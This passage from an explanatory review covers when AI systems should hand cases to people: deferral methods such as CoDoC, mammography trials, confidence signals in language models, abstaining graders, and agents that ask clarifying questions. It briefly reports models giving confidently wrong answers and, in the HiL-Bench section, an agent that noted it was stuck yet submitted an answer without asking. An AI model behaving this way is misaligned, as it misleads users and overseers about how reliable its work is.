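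The data included only cancers that screening had found at the time, so the replay could not credit the model for spotting a cancer that both original readers had missed. Double reading therefore has a sensitivity of 100% by definition, and the replay cannot show whether the new rule would beat the two-reader system used in Germany. Vara, the company that developed the software, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

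People miss more targets when targets become rarer, which was one of the earlier reasons to doubt replays. That reason is weaker here because this rule removes both the least and the most suspicious examinations, and Leibig and colleagues report that cancer is about as common among the referred examinations as in the whole population. The referred examinations may still be harder and more tiring to read.

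### How CoDoC decides when to defer

Searching for the best cut-offs works less well with few past cases. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, point out that many cut-offs may then give the same results on those cases, with no way to tell which will work on new patients. Their system, CoDoC, estimates whether the clinician or the model does better at each score. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023.

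CoDoC is a form of post-hoc deferral, so it can work with a purchased model that nobody is allowed to change. Fitting it takes five steps:

1. Collect past cases that played no part in training the model. For each one, record the model's score z, the confirmed diagnosis y and the clinician's opinion m, where 1 means disease and 0 means no disease.
2. Choose the score θ at which the model starts to report disease, and a weight λ between 0 and 1 for how much sensitivity matters compared with specificity.
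3. Divide the cases into four groups by diagnosis and clinician's opinion, and estimate how the scores are distributed in each group. A smoothing method spreads each case over the neighbouring scores, so that one odd case has little influence on the rule.
4. Calculate the advantage of deferring at each score.
5. Defer at the scores where the advantage is positive. Use a separate set of cases to choose the amount of smoothing.

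The aim is to maximise λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity. Below θ, the model reports no disease. Deferring helps if the clinician catches a case of disease and hurts if the clinician raises a false alarm, so the advantage is

λ · P(z, m = 1 | y = 1) − (1 − λ) · P(z, m = 1 | y = 0).

The first probability is the share of diseased patients who have score z and whom the clinician flags. The second is the same share among healthy patients. At θ and above, the model reports disease. Deferring then helps if the clinician clears a healthy patient and hurts if the clinician misses the disease:

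(1 − λ) · P(z, m = 0 | y = 0) − λ · P(z, m = 0 | y = 1).

Suppose λ is 0.5. Sixty of every 1,000 women with cancer have scores just below θ, and clinicians flag 40 of those 60. Fifty of every 1,000 healthy women have such scores, and clinicians flag 5 of those 50. The advantage of deferring is 0.5 × 0.040 − 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0175, so CoDoC defers these cases to clinicians. At the lowest scores, clinicians might flag 1 of every 1,000 women with cancer and 9 of every 1,000 healthy women. The advantage is then −0.004, so CoDoC uses the model's decision.

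CoDoC compares the clinician with the model only on average over all cases with the same score, so it cannot treat two kinds of scan differently if their scores are the same. This would not be a problem in the running example. If the score is the probability of disease, unusual scans score 0.2 or 0.8 and ambiguous ones 0.3 or 0.7. A rule with separate deferral bands around 0.2 and 0.8 could send the human only the unusual scans and get 918 right, which no single confidence threshold could do.

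### What CoDoC achieved on past cases

The main test used the records of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. Unlike the German replay, it counted cancers that the original readers had missed.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% |
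| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% |

CoDoC with double reading was slightly better than double reading alone on both measures, and cut the number of human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues reported 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 20%, from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%. Another CoDoC setting raised sensitivity to 71.0% but lowered specificity to 95.1%, which would mean about 250 more false positives among these women.

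The version that deferred to a single reader needed only 0.15 readings per woman. Dvijotham and colleagues describe it as more accurate than double reading, but its sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower, equivalent to missing about 13 more of the 414 cancers. They treated a loss of up to 5 points as acceptable in their statistical tests, but a screening programme might not.

CoDoC also did well with a different model on 7,074 American examinations. Specificity rose from 84.5% for radiologists to 90.9%, sensitivity stayed at 96.7%, and the number of readings fell by 53%. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more missed cancer would have lowered sensitivity by about 3 points. Smoothing worked better than searching for cut-offs on these data, where there were few past cases to learn from, but the two methods gave nearly identical results on the larger British dataset.

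The researchers then replayed chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, using five commercial models and the recorded opinions of radiologists. Deferral improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of the models but brought no significant improvement for the two most accurate. To find out whether a better rule could have helped those two, the researchers allowed up to ten deferral bands and fitted them directly to the test cases, which gave the method an unfair advantage. Even then, deferral brought almost no improvement. These two models resemble the one in the second hospital, which was better than the human on every identifiable kind of scan. The test covered only rules based on the model's score, so a rule that used the X-rays themselves might still find cases to defer.

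No clinician worked with CoDoC in any of these tests, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical setting as hypothetical.

### PRAIM: a live study in Germany

Germany's screening programme used a later version of Vara's software. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal. If a radiologist called one of the most suspicious examinations normal, the software showed an alert prompting the radiologist to look again. Two radiologists still read every examination, so the software did not replace a reader.

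Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, and an examination counted as AI-supported if at least one reader used it. After statistical adjustment, AI-supported reading found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for ordinary double reading, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls, in which women return for further tests, were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 38.3 without.

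These results depend heavily on the adjustment. Some radiologists used the software for the examinations tagged normal and switched to their usual viewer for the rest, so Eisemann and colleagues reweighted the examinations to balance the groups by reader and by the model's tag. Before adjustment, the difference in detection was smaller, at 6.4 against 6.0 per 1,000, and the AI-supported group had more recalls, at 44.5 against 38.4. They checked this method by estimating the effect of a placebo that should have had none. The estimate was 0.8%, but its interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check cannot rule out a moderate bias.

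Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all cancers in the AI-supported group. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second reader might have caught some.

More than half of the increase in detection came from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that is confined to the milk ducts and may never cause harm. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. The study did not yet have figures for interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening.

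### MASAI: a randomised trial in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided PRAIM's selection problem by randomly assigning 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, software from a different company gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more. In the other group, two radiologists read every examination without the software.

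*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added results on interval cancers after two years of follow-up.

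| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, without a significant increase in false positives. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to do, but it does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. The AI-supported group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these figures as descriptive.

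Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which was 338/420 with AI support and 262/355 with standard screening. AI support found 76 more cancers at screening (53 invasive and 23 in situ), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Since random assignment makes the two groups similar, most of the other 65 were probably cancers that standard screening would have found in a later round or that would never have caused symptoms. Earlier detection may help patients whose cancers would have been found later, but it leads to unnecessary treatment for those whose cancers would never have caused symptoms.

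MASAI tested routing and advice together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The fall in readings came from routing. The scores and marks probably contributed more to the extra cancers detected, because removing a second reader is unlikely on its own to increase detection.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, cites a non-randomised study in which, as in MASAI, detection rose and reading workload fell. Detection rose by 17% and workload fell by 34%. False positives also fell by 32%, which did not happen in MASAI.

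### Risk scores and human accuracy

MASAI's rule depends on how likely a woman is to have cancer, while a learning-to-defer rule depends on whether a person would be more accurate than the model, so the two can lead to opposite decisions. In the running example, some routine scans have a 98% probability of disease. Under a rule like MASAI's, they would get an extra reader, although the model is right on 98% of them and the human on 95%. An unusual scan with a 20% probability of disease would get only one reader, although the human is 12 points more accurate than the model on such scans.

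Routing by risk can still make sense in screening, where most cancers get high scores and missing one can do serious harm. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, tested the version of the software that MASAI used and found that 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening scored 10. Under MASAI's rule, two people would read nearly all of those cancers. But only 45% of interval cancers scored 10, so the rule would give most of them a single reader.

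A newer version of the same software gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers. A software update can therefore change which women get a second reader under a fixed rule, so a clinic would need to recheck its cut-offs. The company updated the AI models three times during PRAIM.

Neither MASAI nor PRAIM tested learning to defer in live use, because neither trial's software estimated the radiologist's accuracy on the case at hand. PRAIM's cut-offs were chosen from past German screening data so that the software would tag about 60% of examinations as normal and trigger an alert on 1.5%. In the earlier replay, Leibig and colleagues used radiologists' recorded decisions to choose cut-offs, so the cut-offs reflected radiologists' average accuracy but not their accuracy on each case.

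Other clinical studies have tested more selective routing rules on existing data. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring. The deep learning model was better than radiologists at diagnosing early scarring but worse at diagnosing cirrhosis. A decision model that combined their strengths reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92% on the test sets.

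Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added an estimate of the model's uncertainty to learning to defer. When diagnosing fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays, their method deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% without the estimate. Both versions had an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct. Fewer deferrals would save clinicians' time, but the result does not show how accurate clinicians would be on the deferred patients.

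### Leaving images without a human reader

Both live studies kept a human reader for every mammogram. Eisemann and colleagues used PRAIM's data to estimate what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. The number of readings would have fallen by 56.7%. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher, and recalls 15% lower, than with ordinary double reading.

In the AI-supported group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the software had tagged normal, and 20 of them had cancer. If radiologists had not read those examinations, they would have avoided about 94 unnecessary recalls for each cancer missed.

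The number of missed cancers could be higher, because radiologists who used the software could see the normal tag, which may have made them less careful. In the comparison group, where neither reader used the software, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the model would have tagged normal. At that rate, radiologists in the AI-supported group would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. The difference is barely large enough to suggest something other than chance, and the radiologists' choice of which examinations to read with the software could also explain it.

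A Norwegian replay of 30,724 three-dimensional breast scans tested a similar system, in which the model reads every scan first and radiologists read only the high-risk ones. According to Yao and Chae (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, this could reduce human reading by about 70% but would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected.

A live trial that left mammograms unread by radiologists would have to follow women long enough to count interval cancers, because nobody would otherwise discover what the model had missed. It would also have to be large, since the MASAI trial, with more than 100,000 women, could only just rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers.

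### Does fewer readings mean lower costs?

MASAI measured workload in readings, not minutes or money. The average number of readings per woman fell from 2.07 to 1.15, while recalls rose by 1.5 per 1,000 women. With invented prices of €5 per reading and €300 per recall, a clinic would save about €4.60 per woman on readings and spend about €0.45 more on recalls. That would leave about €4.15 per woman to pay for the software, its maintenance and any extra treatment. A clinic would need its own figures for all of these costs to know whether it would save money.

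Routing may save less time than the number of skipped readings suggests, because the examinations that a model clears are often quick to read. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. Skipping the 56.7% tagged normal would save only about 43% of reading time. The researchers could not measure reading times without the software, so the study does not show how much time radiologists saved in practice.

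According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have started to use AI-supported screening, as have other parts of Europe.

### Fraud, moderation and security

The savings from DeCCaF in fraud review and the gains Lykouris and Weng report in content moderation came from simulations. These simulations can show that one assignment rule is better than another under the same assumptions, but they do not measure how much money a bank would save or how many harmful posts a platform would remove.

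Results from live use would also be harder to check than in breast screening, where a missed cancer often becomes apparent within a few years. If a bank blocks a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was legitimate. A security team may not discover an attack that its software labelled a false alarm, and moderators may disagree about whether a post broke the rules.

An organisation could address part of this problem by randomly assigning cases to the routing system or to its usual review process. Experienced reviewers could then check a random sample from each group, including cases no human had seen, without knowing which process had handled them. The organisation would also need to record how long reviewers spent on each case and how long cases waited, since the error rate could be lower just because people did more work.

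## Do language models know when to hand a case to a person?

Language models identify some of the cases they should hand to a person, but in recent tests they missed many others and often gave wrong answers with high confidence. A deferral rule is also harder to build for a model that writes free text or works through a task in many steps than for the classifiers in earlier sections, which pick one label from a short list and give each label a probability.

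A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. These probabilities reflect wording as well as content. If a model writes a 20-token diagnosis and gives each token in it a probability of 0.95, the whole diagnosis has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, even if every likely alternative would have named the same disease. Errors are also harder to define when the output is text. If a radiology report contains nine correct findings and one wrong one, researchers have to decide whether the report counts as a mistake before they can test how well a signal such as token probability predicts mistakes.

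An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files and running code. A system that uses an agent has to choose when during a task to hand over to a person, as well as which tasks to hand over. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each step has an independent 98% chance of being right, and any mistake makes the task fail. The agent then succeeds only 67% of the time, but a rule that defers steps with less than 95% confidence would never involve a person.

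### Which signals predict errors?

The token probability is easiest to use when the answer is a single word. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) used the probability of "yes" to detect findings on chest X-rays, with an AUROC of at most 0.748. That figure measures how well the probability identifies findings, not the model's own mistakes. The models' confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 14 to 51 percentage points, so a hospital could not treat it as the chance that an answer is correct.

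A user can also ask the model how confident it is. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, asked eight openly available models to say whether slices of brain MRI scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. On 1,206 slices from patients treated for brain tumours, no confidence threshold kept any model's error rate to 5% or less, even when the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the correct labels. With a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B could answer 24.4% of the slices, and no other model more than 2.5%.

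The stated confidence depended mostly on which answer the model gave, not on whether it was right. Gemma-4-12B's average confidence was 0.969 when it correctly reported an abnormality and 0.970 when it wrongly reported one. When it reported none, the average was 0.905 whether it was right or wrong. A threshold between these levels would do little more than accept "yes" answers and defer "no" answers. For two models, accepting every "yes" covered more slices than any confidence threshold under a 20% error limit.

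Whether such a rule is safe depends on the patients. About 70% of the slices from tumour patients were abnormal, so most "yes" answers were right. The researchers also tested the models on healthy volunteers, for whom every "yes" was wrong. InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% limit on the volunteers without deferring anything, but it missed 58% of the patients' abnormal slices. A hospital that tested its threshold on healthy people might choose a model that misses most abnormal slices. The models were fairly small. The labels also counted some treatment effects as abnormal, so some apparent errors may be disagreements about what counts as abnormal.

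Models can also fail to abstain when the input gives them no basis for an answer. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), most of the models did not treat a missing or irrelevant image as a reason to abstain. MedGemma never chose "none of the above" when asked to grade the suspicion of cancer on an unrelated photo.

A system can estimate a model's confidence from how often its repeated answers agree, without asking the model how confident it is. In one version that Saketos and colleagues describe, the model answers a question several times, and the system groups equivalent answers and uses the size of the largest group as the confidence level. With free text, the system also has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Strong agreement does not guarantee a right answer, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

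In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) compared several signals on one task, predicting which of two texts people would prefer. Their own signal, called simulated annotators, prompts the model five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averages the resulting probabilities. The table gives results for GPT-4-turbo. AUROC measures how well each signal separates right predictions from wrong ones.

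| Signal | AUROC, chatbot answers | AUROC, summaries | Average calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.642 | 0.731 | 20 to 22 points |
| Stated confidence | 0.550 | 0.548 | 19 to 22 points |
| Simulated annotators | 0.723 | 0.755 | 4 to 10 points |

Stated confidence was barely better than chance. The models are now old, but the 2026 brain MRI results suggest that the problem persists, at least for open models. Jung and colleagues also tried sampling several answers and measuring how much their meanings varied. This took more computation and did about as well as the simpler signals.

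Another option is to train a separate scorer on answers that people have marked right or wrong. The scorer can use the text of the answer or the model's internal activity. According to Sabbaghziarani and colleagues, a study by Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared nine signals, including trained scorers, on medical image questions. The signals differed most among high-confidence answers, the ones a hospital would accept without review.

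### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Many tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by declining, so it should always guess. A developer who trains or selects models by accuracy alone will favour models that guess instead of declining.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer loses t points and the model is right with probability p, guessing earns p − t(1 − p) on average. This is better than declining only if

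p > t / (1 + t).

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the model should answer if it has more than a 50% chance of being right, and with a penalty of 3 points, it needs more than 75%. This is Chow's rule with a loss of 1/(1 + t) for declining, where t is the penalty.

### What RadLE 2.0 measured

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of difficult radiology cases, developed at Ashoka University in India. RadLE 2.0, released in July 2026, penalises confident errors. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a model either gives a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4 or answers "I don't know". A right answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

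The lab tested 16 models on 200 cases. A panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, with accuracy close to that of the radiologists, but it scored fewer points than Claude Fable 5. Several models would have scored much higher if they had declined more often.

A less accurate model can get more points, as the invented example below shows. Both models use full confidence whenever they answer, so each answer gains or loses 10 points.

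| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 110 | 95 |
| Wrong | 90 | 25 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 80 |
| Accuracy over all 200 cases | 55% | 47.5% |
| Error rate on answered cases | 45% | 21% |
| Points | 200 | 700 |

RadLE 2.0 also has a handover index, which combines how reliable a model's answers are when it answers alone, the share of cases it handles alone, and how well it passes uncertain cases to specialists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 ranked first on this index. A well-chosen "I don't know" raises the index but earns no points on the main score, so different models can lead the two. The lab has announced a full paper, which should let readers check how much each part of the index contributes.

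The index is closer to selective prediction than to learning to defer, because it does not account for the radiologist's accuracy on the same case. The radiologists earned less than half of the available points, so handing a case to one of them would not always lead to the right diagnosis.

The main score may also do little to encourage honest use of the middle confidence levels. If lower confidence reduces the gain and the loss by the same proportion, a model gets the highest average score by reporting full confidence, whether its chance of being right is 55% or 95%.

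### Graders that pass uncertain cases to people

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another, because people cannot read millions of answers. A grading error usually means disagreement with human raters. Jung and colleagues designed a grader that judges a pair of texts only when it is confident enough, with a guaranteed minimum rate of agreement with the human majority.

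The procedure starts with 500 pairs that people have already judged. As with the classifiers, it calculates an upper bound on the error rate at each confidence threshold, but it tests the thresholds in order from strictest to loosest and stops at the first failure. It can accept a bad threshold only if the strictest of the bad ones passes its test. This happens with probability at most δ, so the procedure doesn't need to divide δ among the tests. In the hospital example, with δ at 5%, this would lower the bound at 80% coverage from 6.4% to about 5.6%.

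The researchers repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the summary-pair data, with a target of 90% agreement and δ set to 10%.

| Method | Pairs judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 judges when its token probability is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold that just met the target on the sample | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Jung and colleagues' method | 55.7% | 90.8% |

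Jung and colleagues' method starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a stronger one when the first is not confident enough. If the strongest model is also uncertain, it leaves the pair unjudged. A team could send those pairs to human raters, which at this target would be about 4,430 of every 10,000. But the researchers found that the grader tended to abstain on pairs that people found subjective. One rater's answer on such a pair might differ from the majority's, so the team may need several raters for each.

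The guarantee applies only to the kind of judgement people made on the calibration pairs, and graders can do much better on some measures than on others. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a grader looking for rule violations agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how models respond when users disagree with them. Where two human raters agreed, the grader matched them in 84% to 96% of cases on most measures, but in only 44.9% on a measure with four categories for what happened to the disputed claim. Merging the four categories into two raised agreement to 85.2%.

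Legal reasoning was even harder to grade. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), the scores of three automated graders correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human score. The graders agreed on which tested setting was best, so a grader may be accurate enough to compare systems but too inaccurate to judge single cases.

### Agents that stop to ask

An agent can hand over part of a task by asking a question and then carrying on. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* on 300 programming and database tasks. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information in each. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" did not say how short a stop had to be. The agent could get the missing information only by asking for it, and a language model played the human who answered.

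Missed requests are the gaps that the agent never asked about successfully. Needless requests are questions that did not match any gap.

| Model | Missed, database | Needless, database | Missed, programming | Needless, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 44.7% | 76.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 45.7% | 73.0% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 52.5% |
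| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.8% | 45.7% | 65.4% | 73.7% |

The models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when given all the information, but 5% to 39% when they had to ask for missing information. On programming tasks, the range fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The researchers chose tasks that were almost impossible without asking, so agents would probably fail less often in ordinary work, where a guess is sometimes right.

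In 45% of the failures in one category, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer instead of asking a question. A rule that monitored this reasoning might catch some of these cases.

The timing of questions also matters, because many gaps become visible only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 ask questions but not inspect the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. A system that decides only at the start whether to involve a person would miss most of these gaps. But a late question can mean redoing work based on a wrong assumption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each on incompletely specified office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and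 Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Newer models still ask many needless questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 53% concerned a requirement the user had already stated, 23% were unrelated to any requirement, and 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out. Users left out the most on tasks that involved finding information, but only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked questions in more than 5% of those runs.

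The person's answer can also be wrong. In the same tests, 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task. Runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others.

Training can help an agent judge when to ask a question. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters using a reward of 0.3 for each useful question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. On these rewards alone, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being useful. A further reward for the share of gaps found lowers that threshold. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that another trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and proceeding 83.95% of the time.

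A good rule for when to ask should also depend on whether the answer would change what the agent does. *CONTRA* (2026) presents a method for coding agents that writes a program for each possible answer to a question and checks whether the programs behave differently. If they all behave the same way, the agent has no reason to ask. This resembles the value-of-information rule from Wilder and colleagues, but uses differences in program behaviour instead of estimated accuracy. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the choice between searching again and asking a person depends on how many searches have failed and how busy the person is.

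### Why a new model needs a new rule

A deferral rule fitted to one model can fail on a more accurate one. Suppose a company sends a language model's answer to a person whenever the model's stated confidence is below 90%, and the person is right on 90% of those questions. The company then switches to a more accurate model and keeps the same confidence threshold.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Old model | New model |
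|---|---|---|
| Right if the model answers everything | 845 | 899 |
| Answers sent out without review | 700 | 950 |
| Wrong answers among these | 35 | 76 |
| Right answers from the whole system | 935 | 919 |

The new model is more accurate, but it is also confident more often, including when it is wrong. More than twice as many wrong answers go out without review, and system accuracy falls.

Real models can differ in this way. The Decoder reports that Grok 4.5 knows more than its predecessor but gives false answers significantly more often, because it is more confident in its mistakes. Muse Spark 1.1's rate of false answers, by contrast, fell by nearly half because it declined to answer more often. Accuracy can also change quickly. GPT-5 was right on 30% of the 50 cases in the first version of RadLE. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*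 (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for the new model on the same cases, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for specialists. A rule that sent cases to trainees because they beat GPT-5 would need to change for Gemini 3.0 Pro.

The software around a model can also affect how often it asks for help. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) measured how often coding agents asked about incomplete instructions. Claude Haiku asked in 38.3% of runs with one set of tools and 44.5% with another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7%. For a small OpenAI model, switching tools tripled the rate. These comparisons are between different agents and do not test a deferral rule before and after a real switch, but they show how far off a threshold or staffing plan could be after one.

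After changing models, an organisation can recheck a deferral rule for single answers without collecting all its data again. A hospital, for example, can run the new model on old scans and reuse the confirmed diagnoses and the doctors' answers, if the doctors did not see the old model's output and the old scans still resemble current ones. A trained scorer needs new labels if the new model writes different answers. Agents are harder to recheck because a new model takes different actions and reaches points in the task that the old records do not cover, so those records cannot be used to judge whether it should have asked a person for help. The organisation has to run the new agent on test tasks and count its missed and needless requests again.
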